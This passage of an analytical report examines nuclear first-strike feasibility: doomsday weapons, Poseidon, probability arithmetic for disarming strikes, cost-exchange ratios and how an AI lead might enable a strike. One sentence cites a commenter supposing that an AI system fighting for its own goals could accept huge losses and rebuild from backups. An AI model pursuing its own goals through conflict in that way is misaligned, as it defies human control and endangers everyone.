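Kahn did not recommend building one. He thought it would be frightening, relatively cheap and very hard to stop, but not controllable enough, because a failure would kill too many people too automatically. To illustrate his objection with invented numbers, suppose that without the machine there is a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people. The machine cuts the chance of war to 0.1 percent but adds a 0.1 percent chance of going off by accident, and either event would kill eight billion. The yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, but expected deaths rise from one million a year to 16 million.

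The most commonly discussed version is a salted bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to produce large amounts of long-lasting fallout. The physicist Leo Szilard described one in 1950 as a warning about where the arms race might lead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state could threaten to set off a massive one "safely" at home. Interceptors couldn't stop the bomb because it wouldn't have to travel. But some of the worst fallout would probably land on the country that used it and its neighbours, and nobody has shown that such a bomb would harm a distant attacker badly enough to deter an attack.

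The threat is also hard to believe. If leaders can cancel the explosion, the attacker may bet that they will. If they can't, a faulty sensor could set it off, killing them and everyone they are trying to protect. Soviet leaders considered automatic retaliation with ordinary missiles in the 1980s and didn't adopt it, so a machine that would kill their own survivors would presumably have appealed to them even less. A doomsday threat also wouldn't help much against an opponent that took what it wanted in small steps, because no single step would be worth ending the world over.

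The threat also deters only an attacker with something to lose. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that an AI system fighting for its own goals might accept losing 99 percent of its side if it could rebuild from backups. The paper's author agrees that such an attacker would be willing to strike with a smaller advantage, whereas a democratic government would want to be nearly certain of escaping catastrophic retaliation.

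### A hedge, or an answer to missile defence?

The best case for treating these weapons as a hedge rests on uncertainty. William Alberque, a former arms control official, argues in Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα* that this uncertainty is part of Poseidon's value. Even an unreliable weapon could worry a leader unwilling to be hit at all. If a surviving submarine launched six Poseidons, each with a 30 percent chance of reaching its target, the chance that at least one got through would be 88 percent, provided no shared flaw made them all fail.

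Unconventional delivery systems would matter most to an attacker counting on missile defence to stop the last few weapons. In the earlier calculation, 44 interceptors had a 94 percent chance of stopping seven warheads without decoys. If one of the seven were a torpedo with an even chance of success, the attacker's chance of escaping all damage would fall to about 49 percent.

But the weapons are few, and most would be at known sites in peacetime. Richard Connolly, a specialist on Russian defence policy, said Russia doesn't have many Poseidons, according to Slovenske novice. Nilsen reports that the *Khabarovsk* will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a dedicated Poseidon facility, and that the next submarine should go to the Northern Fleet. An attacker would have to add only a few bases and launch pads to a list of about 400 targets.

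The *Khabarovsk* would be harder to destroy at sea, but it would survive for the same reasons as a Borei, the missile submarine whose hull design it adapts, so a detection breakthrough that exposed one would probably expose the other. Poseidon would be a more independent hedge if Russia learned to leave the torpedoes waiting in the ocean, but there is no public evidence that it has.

Their origin also suggests Russia built them mainly to get past defences. TASS says work on Burevestnik began after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both countries' missile defences. That purpose could become more important if defences improve. Pimpale sets the scenario of an AI-enabled first strike between 2032 and 2038, when some Poseidons may be on patrol.

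For now, Russia would gain more from keeping one extra Borei at sea than from a submarine with six Poseidons. The Borei would add 64 warheads. Even if all six Poseidons reached their targets, they would deliver more warheads than the Borei only if American defences could stop more than 90 percent of the Borei's.

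## How do the chances of success combine?

A disarming strike succeeds only if every task in it succeeds, so the overall odds can be poor even when the odds on each task are good. The overall odds also depend on whether the tasks tend to fail together and on whether the attacker has a second way to stop a weapon if the first fails.

Unless they come from a named study, the probabilities below are round numbers that illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of any real attack.

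### The product rule

If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of the separate chances:

P = p1 × p2 × … × pk

A disarming strike can be divided into five tasks: destroying the silos, the mobile launchers, the submarines and the bombers, and preventing launch on warning. If each task has a 90 percent chance of success, the attacker completes all five 59 percent of the time. To complete all five 95 percent of the time, it needs about a 99 percent chance on each.

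Most of these tasks consist of many smaller ones. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of sinking each of six submarines has a 74 percent chance of sinking all six. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The next table shows how reliable an attack on each target must be for a 99 percent chance of completing the task.

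| Task | Targets | Chance needed on each | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink the American missile submarines at sea | 8 | 99.87% | 1 in 800 |
| Destroy China's intercontinental mobile launchers | 132 | 99.992% | 1 in 13,000 |
| Destroy China's silos | 343 | 99.997% | 1 in 34,000 |

In theory, extra warheads could achieve this against silos. If five warheads each have an independent 90 percent chance of destroying the same silo, all five would fail only once in 100,000 attempts. But an attacker can't aim extra warheads at a submarine it hasn't found.

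*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a thought experiment about war between distant civilisations, applies the product rule to an attacker's chance of escaping punishment. The attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid an attack by a third civilisation. If it has a 95 percent chance of meeting each condition, its chance of being punished is still almost 19 percent. At 90 percent each, that chance rises to 34 percent. The last condition also applies on Earth, where an American president who used most of the country's deployed warheads on China would still have to worry about Russia.

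### What a single breakthrough buys

Suppose an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at each of the five tasks, and so a 3 percent chance of completing them all. If a new sensor then raises the attacker's chance of sinking every submarine from 50 to 99 percent, the overall chance rises only to 6 percent, and the attack would still very probably fail.

The same sensor would be worth far more to an attacker that had nearly solved everything else.

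| Chance on each of the other four tasks | Overall chance, submarines at 0.5 | Overall chance, submarines at 0.99 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| 0.8 | 20% | 41% | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 33% | 65% | 32 points |
| 0.95 | 41% | 81% | 40 points |
| 0.99 | 48% | 95% | 47 points |

The breakthrough nearly doubles the overall chance in every row, which achieves little when that chance starts at 3 percent but brings the attacker close to certainty when it starts at 48 percent. Each task the attacker solves therefore makes solving the next one more valuable. A government might reasonably dismiss a rival's submarine research while the rival's radar satellites are poor, but it would have to reconsider once the satellites improved, even if the submarine research had made no progress.

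Press (2023) makes a similar argument, without the arithmetic, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. He thinks that none of the trends in accuracy, sensors and missile defence is likely to be transformative alone, but that together they make old assumptions about survivable forces unsafe. The product rule supports both claims, but it doesn't show how far each trend has gone.

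An equal improvement helps the attacker most on its weakest task. Raising the chance of success on one task from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the overall chance by 1.2, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the overall chance by only 1.11. The defender doesn't need to protect every leg equally well, because the whole attack fails if there is one task the attacker can't do. This supports the earlier case for a triad, with which Press agrees.

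### When tasks succeed or fail together

The product rule assumes that success at one task makes success at another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the separate chances determine only a range:

max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pk − (k − 1)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest p

Suppose each of five tasks fails in 10 of 100 attacks, and any failure spoils the attack. If no two failures occur in the same attack, 50 attacks succeed. If all the failures occur in the same 10 attacks, 90 succeed. Five tasks that each have a 0.9 chance of success therefore have a joint chance between 0.5 and 0.9. The product rule gives 0.59, which is near the bottom of that range.

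The overall chance of success can never be higher than that of the least likely task. If four tasks each have a 0.99 chance of success and the fifth has a 0.3 chance, the overall chance is between 0.26 and 0.30, however the tasks are related.

Whether tasks tend to succeed or fail together matters most when each has a moderate chance of success. Five tasks with a 50 percent chance each have a 3 percent chance of all succeeding if they are independent, but the chance could be as high as 50 percent if they are not. A critic who multiplies several modest probabilities and concludes that an attack is all but impossible is therefore relying heavily on the assumption of independence. That assumption makes little difference for an attacker that wants near-certainty. To have a 95 percent chance of overall success, the attacker needs at least 95 percent on each of the five tasks, even if their failures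 always coincide. If the failures never coincide, 99 percent on each task is still enough.

Several tasks depend on surprise, because it catches much of each leg at its bases. Suppose that the attacker achieves surprise 70 percent of the time, and that each of the five tasks has a 98 percent chance of success with surprise and a 50 percent chance without it. Each task's average chance of success is then about 84 percent, and multiplying the five averages gives 41 percent. The true chance of complete success is 64 percent, because an attack that goes well against one leg tends to go well against the others.

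*Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter, 2016) cites RAND estimates that support treating the victim's alert level as a shared factor. RAND estimated that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive an American first strike in 2017 if China's forces were at a low level of alert, and 41 to 72 if they were at a high one.

Other links between tasks hurt the attacker. Press points out that a successful attack on mobile systems may take time, which warns the victim that a broader attack is under way. The tasks also draw on the same supply of weapons, since a warhead aimed at a stretch of road can't also hit a silo. Conflicts like these push the overall chance towards the lower limit.

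### One method against a hundred launchers

A common cause is one factor that makes several parts of the attack succeed or fail together. Its effect is largest when the attacker uses the same method against many similar targets.

Suppose that an attacker relies on one method to find 100 mobile launchers. There is a 90 percent chance that the method works as intended, in which case the attacker has a 0.999 chance of destroying each launcher. There is a 10 percent chance that the victim has a countermeasure the attacker never noticed, in which case the chance for each launcher is only 0.5. The chance of destroying all 100 is

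0.9 × 0.999^100 + 0.1 × 0.5^100 ≈ 0.81

Averaged over both cases, the attacker has a 94.9 percent chance of destroying any particular launcher. If the outcome for each launcher were independent, with that chance of destruction, the attacker would destroy all 100 only about 0.5 percent of the time. The table compares the two situations.

| | Independent failures | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
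| Launchers that survive on average | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none survives | 0.5% | 81% |
| Chance that ten or fewer survive | 99% | 90% |

Leaders with different standards of success would prefer different columns. A leader unwilling to be hit at all would much prefer the shared method, because it fails disastrously in a few attacks, while independent failures leave a few survivors almost every time. A leader willing to accept ten warheads, assuming one per launcher, would do better with independent failures, because a failure of the shared method would leave about 50 launchers.

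As with the hidden group of launchers, extra weapons could not lift the overall chance above 90 percent. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, uses the same structure for interceptors:

chance of stopping a warhead = (1 − chance of a common failure) × chance of stopping it if there is none

The failures that Wilkening treats as common to all interceptors include a radar losing the target. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) adds that the same component could fail in every interceptor.

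In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq's badly designed missiles broke up and swerved in flight, so American Patriot interceptors faced decoys and swerving targets that Iraq had not intended to create. Wilkening estimates that each interceptor had a 9 to 25 percent chance of success, possibly less, which is well below the original estimates.

An attacker could also create a common cause of failure by adding a data link to its missiles. The link would let the attacker send a missile a new aim point during its flight, which might be necessary to hit a moving launcher. Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally avoid relying on outside signals, partly because a receiver would give an enemy a way to corrupt the weapon. The victim might therefore be able to use the link to misdirect every warhead.

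The attacker could measure the 0.999 in this example much more easily than the 90 percent. Press notes that the United States practised on real Soviet patrols. Such practice shows how often trackers lose a target, but it can't reveal a countermeasure that the victim is saving for a war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker also can't rehearse a strike on every submarine at once.

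### Three ways to stop a weapon

The attacker must stop every weapon, but it can stop each one by destroying it, cutting the command links that would carry its launch order, or intercepting it. Counting every weapon that survives the strike as a failure therefore understates the attacker's chances, because some survivors may still be blocked or intercepted.

Let d be the chance of destroying a weapon, c the chance that its crew gets no order, and i the chance of intercepting it after launch. If everything is independent, then for N weapons with one warhead each,

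chance that none lands = [1 − (1 − d) × (1 − c) × (1 − i)]^N

The table applies this to 100 weapons.

| Destroyed (d) | No order (c) | Intercepted (i) | Warheads that land on average | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | almost nil |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 99% |

Destroying 90 percent of the weapons is a poor result by itself, but with two imperfect layers of defence behind it, the attacker does as well as if it had destroyed 99 percent. This calculation is central to the case for taking a disarming strike seriously. Press thinks improved defences are making it a real possibility to "mop up" the few weapons that survive, and the last row shows how much that could help an attacker that had already destroyed most of the weapons.

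The overall chance of success for five tasks, each with a 0.9 chance of success, improves in the same way. At least one task fails in 41 percent of attacks. If interceptors and cut command links together stopped every surviving weapon in 60 percent of those cases, the chance that no weapon lands would rise from 59 to 84 percent.

Glaser and Fetter work through such a chain for China's force in 2016. They expect about 25 mobile missiles to survive an American attack and a fifth of those to malfunction, which leaves 20. The United States fires two interceptors at each warhead, each with a 30 percent chance of hitting, and about ten warheads get through. If cut command links also kept half the crews from receiving a launch order, about five would get through. Glaser and Fetter, however, expect most of the warheads to get through if China uses decoys and attacks the American radars.

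The result is very different for China's present force of 132 intercontinental mobile launchers. If all of them survived and the other assumptions stayed the same, about 106 missiles would launch. At two interceptors per warhead, the 44 American interceptors could engage only 22 warheads and would stop about 11. Even if each missile carried only one warhead, more than 90 would land. In the model, i falls as the number of surviving launchers grows.

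Retaliation also requires several things to go right together. Glaser and Fetter's judgement that the 25 missiles would survive and fire depends on China putting its forces on alert early, being able to launch from unprepared sites, operating its launchers well, and getting orders through after an attack on its command system. If each of these four conditions had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 66 percent. Glaser and Fetter accept that if any condition failed, the American attack would probably be much more effective.

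Command failures also tend to affect many weapons at once. In the table's third row, each crew has an independent 50 percent chance of getting no order. Suppose instead that either all the crews get the order or none do, with a 50 percent chance of each. The average number of warheads that land is still one, but the chance that none lands rises from 37 to 57 percent.

The attacker may be unable to know which of these outcomes to expect. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that approach their targets from orbit, considers an attempt to kill the American leadership during a severe crisis. The attacker could not be sure whether the United States had already moved a presidential successor to a secure site, as it reportedly does during State of the Union addresses. One successor at such a site could reduce c from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for the entire force.

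### How early warning undoes several layers

Multiplying the layers' chances of success is valid only if the layers fail independently. *Simple ballistic-missile-defense model to help decision makers* describes a layered missile defence as "a succession of independent systems". That may be a reasonable starting point for interceptors that use different sensors, but it describes a disarming strike poorly, because a victim that detects the attack in time can weaken all three layers at once.

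If the victim has usable warning, it can send orders before its communication links fail and launch more weapons before the attack destroys them. The attacker's interceptors then face a larger, better organised salvo, and their radars may be under attack. The next table starts from the fourth row of the previous one and adds invented figures for a victim with warning.

| | No usable warning | Warning in time |
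|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying each weapon | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a crew gets no order | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of intercepting each warhead | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Warheads that land, out of 100 | 0.1 | 33 |
| Chance that none lands | 90% | almost nil |

If the victim has a 20 percent chance of getting warning in time, the attacker has a 72 percent chance of escaping all damage, and an average of almost seven warheads land. An analyst who averaged each layer separately and then multiplied the averages would expect about two, less than a third of the correct number, even though each average was right. A fourth layer would help only if early warning did not weaken it too.

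Efforts to improve one part of the attack can also undermine another. Flight tests would make orbital weapons more reliable, and an attacker might need them to be confident that its warheads could survive re-entry. But *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* points out that the United States would detect the tests, and this would make it more alert.

Some links between layers favour the attacker. If a cyber operation delays the victim's orders, as Winter-Levy suggests it might, the attacker has more time to find the victim's weapons, so a temporary rise in c would also raise d.

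### Average survivors and the chance of none

The silo calculations showed that a low average number of survivors doesn't guarantee a good chance of none. If survivors are few and independent,

chance that none survives ≈ e^(−average number of survivors)

If an average of one weapon survives, there is a 37 percent chance that none do. If the average is three, that chance is only 5 percent. For a 95 percent chance that none survive, the average must fall to about 0.05, or one surviving weapon in every 20 attacks.

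A standard once used by the American missile defence programme shows the difference between stopping nearly every warhead and stopping all of them. It called for 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an incoming attack. For an attack of 20 warheads, Wilkening interprets this as a 95 percent chance that no more than one gets through. He calculates that a defence meeting this standard would have only about a two-thirds chance of stopping all 20.

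Glaser and Fetter estimate that a US strike on China's 20 older silos would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of leaving no missile intact, and at least a 90 percent chance of leaving no more than one. Here too, uncertainty about the weapons' performance affects the chance of complete success much more than the chance of near-success.

An average also doesn't show whether warheads survive independently or together. A submarine with 64 warheads and a 5 percent chance of survival contributes an average of 3.2 surviving warheads, and so do 64 single-warhead launchers that each have an independent 5 percent chance. But the submarine's warheads either all survive or are all destroyed, so the attacker has a 95 percent chance of facing none of them, compared with a 4 percent chance of facing none from the launchers.

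### When are the odds good enough?

A probability of success doesn't settle whether a leader would attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, derives a break-even formula. The leader gains by attacking only if success is worth at least

[cost of the attack + (1 − P) × damage if it fails] ÷ P

If we ignore losses from the attack itself, a first strike with a 59 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain from success is at least 69 percent as large as the damage from failure. That minimum falls to about 5 percent with a 95 percent chance of success, and about 1 percent with a 99 percent chance. If failure means losing several cities, it is hard to think of a peacetime gain worth even 1 percent of that.

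Strategists disagree about how far this reasoning protects a vulnerable arsenal. Press describes optimists, who think even a small chance of terrible retaliation deters most rational attackers, and pessimists, who want assured retaliation because deterrence must also work against an enraged or desperate enemy.

The disagreement matters most in a crisis, when a leader may fear an enemy attack. The break-even formula treats waiting as safe, but the leader no longer can. Suppose retaliation after an incomplete strike would do half as much damage as the enemy's full attack. By this crude measure, a strike with a 59 percent chance of complete success looks better than waiting once the leader thinks the enemy is more than about 20 percent likely to attack. The calculation ignores everyone the strike would kill in the other country, and it depends on a guess about the enemy's intentions.

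But the crisis that makes a leader most willing to strike would also lead the victim to disperse its forces. If each of the five tasks then had only an even chance of success, complete success would be about 3 percent likely, and striking would look better only if the leader thought an enemy attack was at least 48 percent likely. The true threshold would be even higher, because more weapons would survive a failed strike on a dispersed force, making the retaliation worse.

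## Is it cheaper to threaten nuclear forces or to protect them?

A country that fears a disarming strike can add silos, launchers or decoys, and the attacker must then buy more weapons and sensors to deal with them. Which side can keep this up depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, or what one side must spend to cancel a unit of the other side's spending. For a disarming strike,

cost-exchange ratio = attacker's cost of defeating one more weapon ÷ victim's cost of adding it

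If threatening nuclear forces costs more than protecting them, a victim with the same budget can outbuild the attacker. A richer attacker may still win the race, but at a cost ratio of three to one, it needs more than three times the victim's budget.

### Nitze's test for missile defence

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, turned this ratio into a rule for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (2010), he said in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 that the shield should be deployed only if it worked, could survive attack and was cost-effective at the margin, meaning that an extra unit of defence had to cost less than an extra unit of offence.

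According to a presidential directive quoted in a State Department record, the reason for the third condition was that Soviet leaders would have a strong incentive not to build new missiles if the missiles cost them more than the United States would pay to defeat them.

Daniel Graham, a retired general who had led a campaign for missile defence, claimed that the conditions were meant to kill the programme. General William Burns, who had served on Nitze's negotiating team, replied that they would only prevent a hasty deployment of weapons that might not work. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reports both views.

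People also disagreed about the cost ratio. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that missile defence was no longer at a cost disadvantage. It also cited a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the defence. Both sides were guessing at the prices of weapons that did not exist, and forecasts about AI-designed weapons have the same weakness.

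Nitze's third condition concerns marginal cost, the cost of adding one more unit, which excludes money already spent. The United States, for example, has roughly 1,900 warheads in reserve, and putting one on a missile with room for it costs little, however much the warhead cost to develop and build. The attacker can therefore target new silos cheaply until it runs out of reserve warheads or space on its missiles, after which it must pay for new weapons.

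### Warheads against new silos

No public prices exist for Chinese silos. Pimpale puts the silo for an American missile interceptor, a roughly comparable underground structure, at about $21 million.

An Ohio-class submarine carries about 90 warheads on 20 missiles, so aiming two warheads at a silo uses a little under half a missile. An empty $21 million silo therefore costs less than the attack on it if a new submarine missile costs more than about $47 million, including its warheads and its share of the submarine. It very probably does, given that the new American air-launched cruise missile, a much smaller weapon, will cost about $26 million with its warhead.

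The result reverses if every silo needs its own missile. If both countries pay the same for a missile, the victim buys a whole missile and a silo, while the attacker uses less than half a missile to destroy them. New silos favour the victim only if many are empty and the attacker can't tell which, as in the abandoned American plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 silos. China may have reached a similar position with its half-filled desert fields, whether or not it meant to. These figures are rough because Chinese construction could cost far less than American.

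### Radar satellites against panels and netting

Li calculated that panels cutting a launcher's radar reflection to a fifth would force the attacker to use 50 satellites instead of 21. At a hypothetical price of $100 million per satellite, the extra 29 would cost $2.9 billion. China would spend less than that if it could fit panels to its 132 mobile launchers for under $22 million each. If AI cut the price of satellites by 90 percent and left the price of panels unchanged, the limit would fall to $2.2 million per launcher, which is probably still more than the panels would cost, since they are flat sheets of metal.

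Netting also looks cheap compared with a barrage. One warhead can cover about 6 kilometres of road, so at $26 million per warhead, a barrage costs the attacker more than $4 million per kilometre. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise expects that the victim could invest cheaply in camouflage and decoys, though it gives no prices. Decoys cost more to maintain because they need crews.

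Protecting nuclear forces is so much cheaper than threatening them that poor price data hardly affect the comparison. The gap narrows if better sensors force the defender to move its launchers into expensive sealed tunnels.

### Attack submarines and drones against missile submarines

Stefanick expects that hunting American missile submarines would cost an enormous amount, with a highly uncertain result. The United States also spends less on protecting its submarines because they hide in the open ocean without escorts, while Russia and China have to pay for defended bastions.

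The attacker's cost of trailing missile submarines depends on how many are at sea. Suppose that an attack submarine spends a third of its time on station, so that following one target continuously takes three. If both kinds of submarine cost the same, the attacker must spend three times as much on trailing a missile submarine as the victim spent on the submarine itself. But China usually has at most one of its six missile submarines on patrol, so three attack submarines could follow it. By sending out four, China would raise the requirement to 12, almost a quarter of the American attack submarine fleet, without buying any more submarines.

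Drones might be cheaper, but estimates of the number needed to cover a large ocean area range from about 1,000 to 100,000, depending on how the drones call for replacements. A tenfold fall in price would matter less than that hundredfold uncertainty. The defender's cost advantage is therefore fairly secure for the American fleet and much less secure for the Chinese fleet.

### Interceptors against missiles

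Pimpale forecasts that AI will help cut the price of an American long-range interceptor from about $70 million, a 2011 figure, to $3 million. The forecast does not extend to the interceptor's silo, because construction is mostly manual labour and materials. He suggests keeping several interceptors in each silo to share that cost, and the last column of the table assumes ten per silo.

| | Today | Forecast, one per silo | Forecast, ten per silo |
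|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | $70 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Its share of the silo | $21 million | $21 million | $2.1 million |
| Four interceptors for one warhead | $364 million | $96 million | about $20 million |

With one interceptor per silo, making each interceptor 23 times cheaper cuts the cost of the whole defence by less than a factor of four. Putting several interceptors in each silo saves more, as would putting several kill vehicles on each interceptor. The victim can respond with balloon decoys, which cost far less than even a $3 million interceptor.

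Interceptors in orbit can be affordable in total yet cost more at the margin than the missiles they counter. A superpower could easily afford Pimpale's constellation at his forecast price of $20 billion. But he allows 10,000 interceptors for each additional missile launched from the same place, and at the same price per interceptor those would cost $2 billion. The American Physical Society's more favourable figure of 1,600 for a solid-fuel missile would still mean spending $320 million. The constellation fails Nitze's test unless the additional missile costs more than that.

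The attacker's best reply is that it would destroy most of the missiles first. If only 5 percent survive, the victim must buy 20 missiles to be able to launch one more, on average. The $320 million then comes to $16 million for each missile the victim buys, plus the cost of the warheads aimed at it, which could bring the ratio close to or below one. However, this calculation assumes missiles survive individually, whereas a single surviving submarine could fire 16 from the same place.

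### Pimpale's argument for an inverted ratio

Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence has lasted because meeting all the requirements of a disarming strike costs too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles wins the arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stayed the same, building more interceptors would make sense.

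The argument depends on why aerospace products are expensive. Much of their cost is intellectual work such as design, testing plans, contracts and compliance, which AI might automate without any progress in robotics. Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|
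| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers and analysis, with some test hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts and compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and parts |

Satellite parts could also become cheaper. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and qualification tests. Military products might fall further in price because they involve more paperwork and need staff with security clearances, whereas an AI system would need clearance only once.

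An attacker with these savings could build satellites, interceptors and new missiles at the same time. The victim would pay more for each new silo than the attacker paid to defeat it. Pimpale also thinks this arms race would be harder to stop than past ones, which ended in treaties partly because both sides found them similarly expensive. A country whose costs kept falling would gain by continuing.

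### How much cheaper could the weapons become?

The company accounts support a large saving, though a smaller one than the example needs. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, the remaining costs would be 31 to 51 percent of the original total, making the product two to three times cheaper. If those remaining costs were split equally among manual labour, office work and parts, and AI also eliminated the office work and cut the price of parts by 90 percent, the product would be five to nine times cheaper.

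That comes close to Pimpale's general forecast of a tenfold reduction. But a fall in an interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and a defence that fires four interceptors at each warhead would still spend more than the attacker.

Pimpale also cites a 2021 measure of how exposed industries are to AI, on which aerospace manufacturing ranks in the 70th percentile. Exposure does not measure how far prices will fall. Real estate scores about the same, but a house would still need land, bricks and builders.

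A more basic problem is that research and development is largely a fixed cost. If an interceptor costs $5 billion to design, that adds $100 million to the price of each unit in a batch of 50, but only $50,000 in a batch of 100,000. AI therefore saves the most per unit on weapons bought in small numbers, while the attacker would need huge numbers. Star trackers are expensive because their design cost is spread over few units, so an order for 100,000 would lower the price considerably even without AI. Cheaper design would still let the attacker start more projects at once, so it lowers the total cost more than the marginal cost.

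Some of the expected savings have little to do with AI. Pimpale thinks a company such as SpaceX could already build the $70 million interceptor for perhaps a quarter of the price. Getting from there to $3 million would take a sixfold reduction, which is much more believable than a 23-fold reduction from $70 million. A rival could make the same improvements in purchasing without having better AI.

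Physical work also limits the attacker's speed. Suppose a ten-year programme consists of six years of design and four years of testing, production and launches. If AI made design ten times faster, the programme would take 4.6 years, and even instant design would leave four. Pimpale accepts that development eventually has to wait for experiments. His main doubt is about mass production, which relies on factory know-how that AI may struggle to learn because people rarely write it down.

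### A victim with slightly older AI

Pimpale's example assumes that the victim's costs stay the same. That is reasonable for a country with no useful AI, but a country that is merely behind would get the same savings later. If AI makes weapons ten times cheaper every five years, at a steady rate, then

attacker's price advantage = 10^(victim's delay in years ÷ 5)

| Victim's delay | Attacker's price advantage |
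|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 2.5 times |
| 5 years | 10 times |
| 10 years | 100 times |

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by seven months. A lead that size would hardly change any of the ratios above. In his example, the attacker would need to be ten years ahead to reduce the ratio from ten to one tenth.

The lead could matter much more if prices fell suddenly. If the whole tenfold reduction came within a year, a victim two years behind would face the full disadvantage for about a year. Pimpale also expects a lead to grow once AI helps develop better AI. But he says AI secrets spread quickly today. Rivals, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, soon copied the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model.

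Russia is in a weaker position than China. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on openly available AI models several years behind the best, and it would also have to fit them into its own arms industry.

### Can the victim respond in time?

Even a cheap countermeasure is useless if it is ready only after the attack. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could be ready to strike in two to five years. The table compares the time each side might need. The figures are his forecasts, except those for the silo fields.

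| Project | Side | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Netting and decoys for mobile launchers | Victim | Weeks to months |
| New satellites | Either | At least 1 to 2 years |
| Surveillance system for finding submarines | Attacker | 2 to 4 years |
| Missile defence against a weakened force | Attacker | 3 to 5 years |
| China's three silo fields | Victim | Over 5 years so far, with many silos perhaps still empty |
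| New missile submarines, even with advanced AI | Victim | 5 to 7 years |

The victim also has to notice the threat first, so

period of exposure = time before the victim notices + time the victim needs − time the attacker needs

If the attacker takes three years to build a radar constellation and the victim notices after one, the victim can have netting for its mobile launchers ready in six months, a year and a half before the constellation is finished. If the attacker keeps the constellation secret until it is finished, the launchers are exposed for six months. A victim that notices after one year but needs six more years to build new submarines is exposed for four years. Protection is therefore simple and quick for mobile launchers, but not for submarines or silos.

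Past responses suggest that governments may be slow to decide to build but can build quickly once they do. American engineers designed Nike Zeus, an early missile defence, when planners expected to face only a few dozen Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles in September 1961 but hundreds of missiles by the middle of the decade, and the United States had to change its plans. The Soviet Union had reasons to build them besides countering American defences, so the buildup is better evidence of how fast a country can expand its arsenal than of why it does so.

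The Soviet Union was slower to adapt its submarine operations. The US Navy was trailing Soviet submarines by the late 1960s, but they did not retreat to their bastions until the 1980s. China took even longer. By Wu's estimates, its ability to retaliate was already far from assured in 1984, but it did not start building its large silo fields until 2020. An attacker that needed only two to five years would be ready before a defender that slow had responded.

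*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived earlier inventions because they arrived slowly enough for rivals to adjust. According to the essay, the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike if it had suddenly acquired a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. But by its estimate, a large missile defence would take at least three years to build, which would give a rival time to respond.

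The victim's fastest response is to disperse its forces, which requires no construction. Dispersal is hard to sustain for years, but it could protect part of the force while slower projects are completed.

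## Could a large AI lead meet all the requirements together?

In the earlier example of five tasks, each with even odds of success, a sensor that raised the chance of sinking every submarine to 99 percent lifted the overall odds only from 3 to 6 percent. An AI lead, meaning a state's advantage over its rivals in building and using AI systems, might do far more, because the same systems could help with every task. Raising all five chances to 99 percent would bring the overall odds to 95 percent.

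### The case that it could

Pimpale makes the most detailed case. He assumes that by some point between 2032 and 2038, AI systems can do almost all routine office work and most programming. They work around the clock and share information, but they need not be superintelligent. Engineers give them a project's software, electronics, calculations and paperwork, and do the experiments themselves. The same number of engineers could then develop radar satellites, better guidance and missile defences at once.

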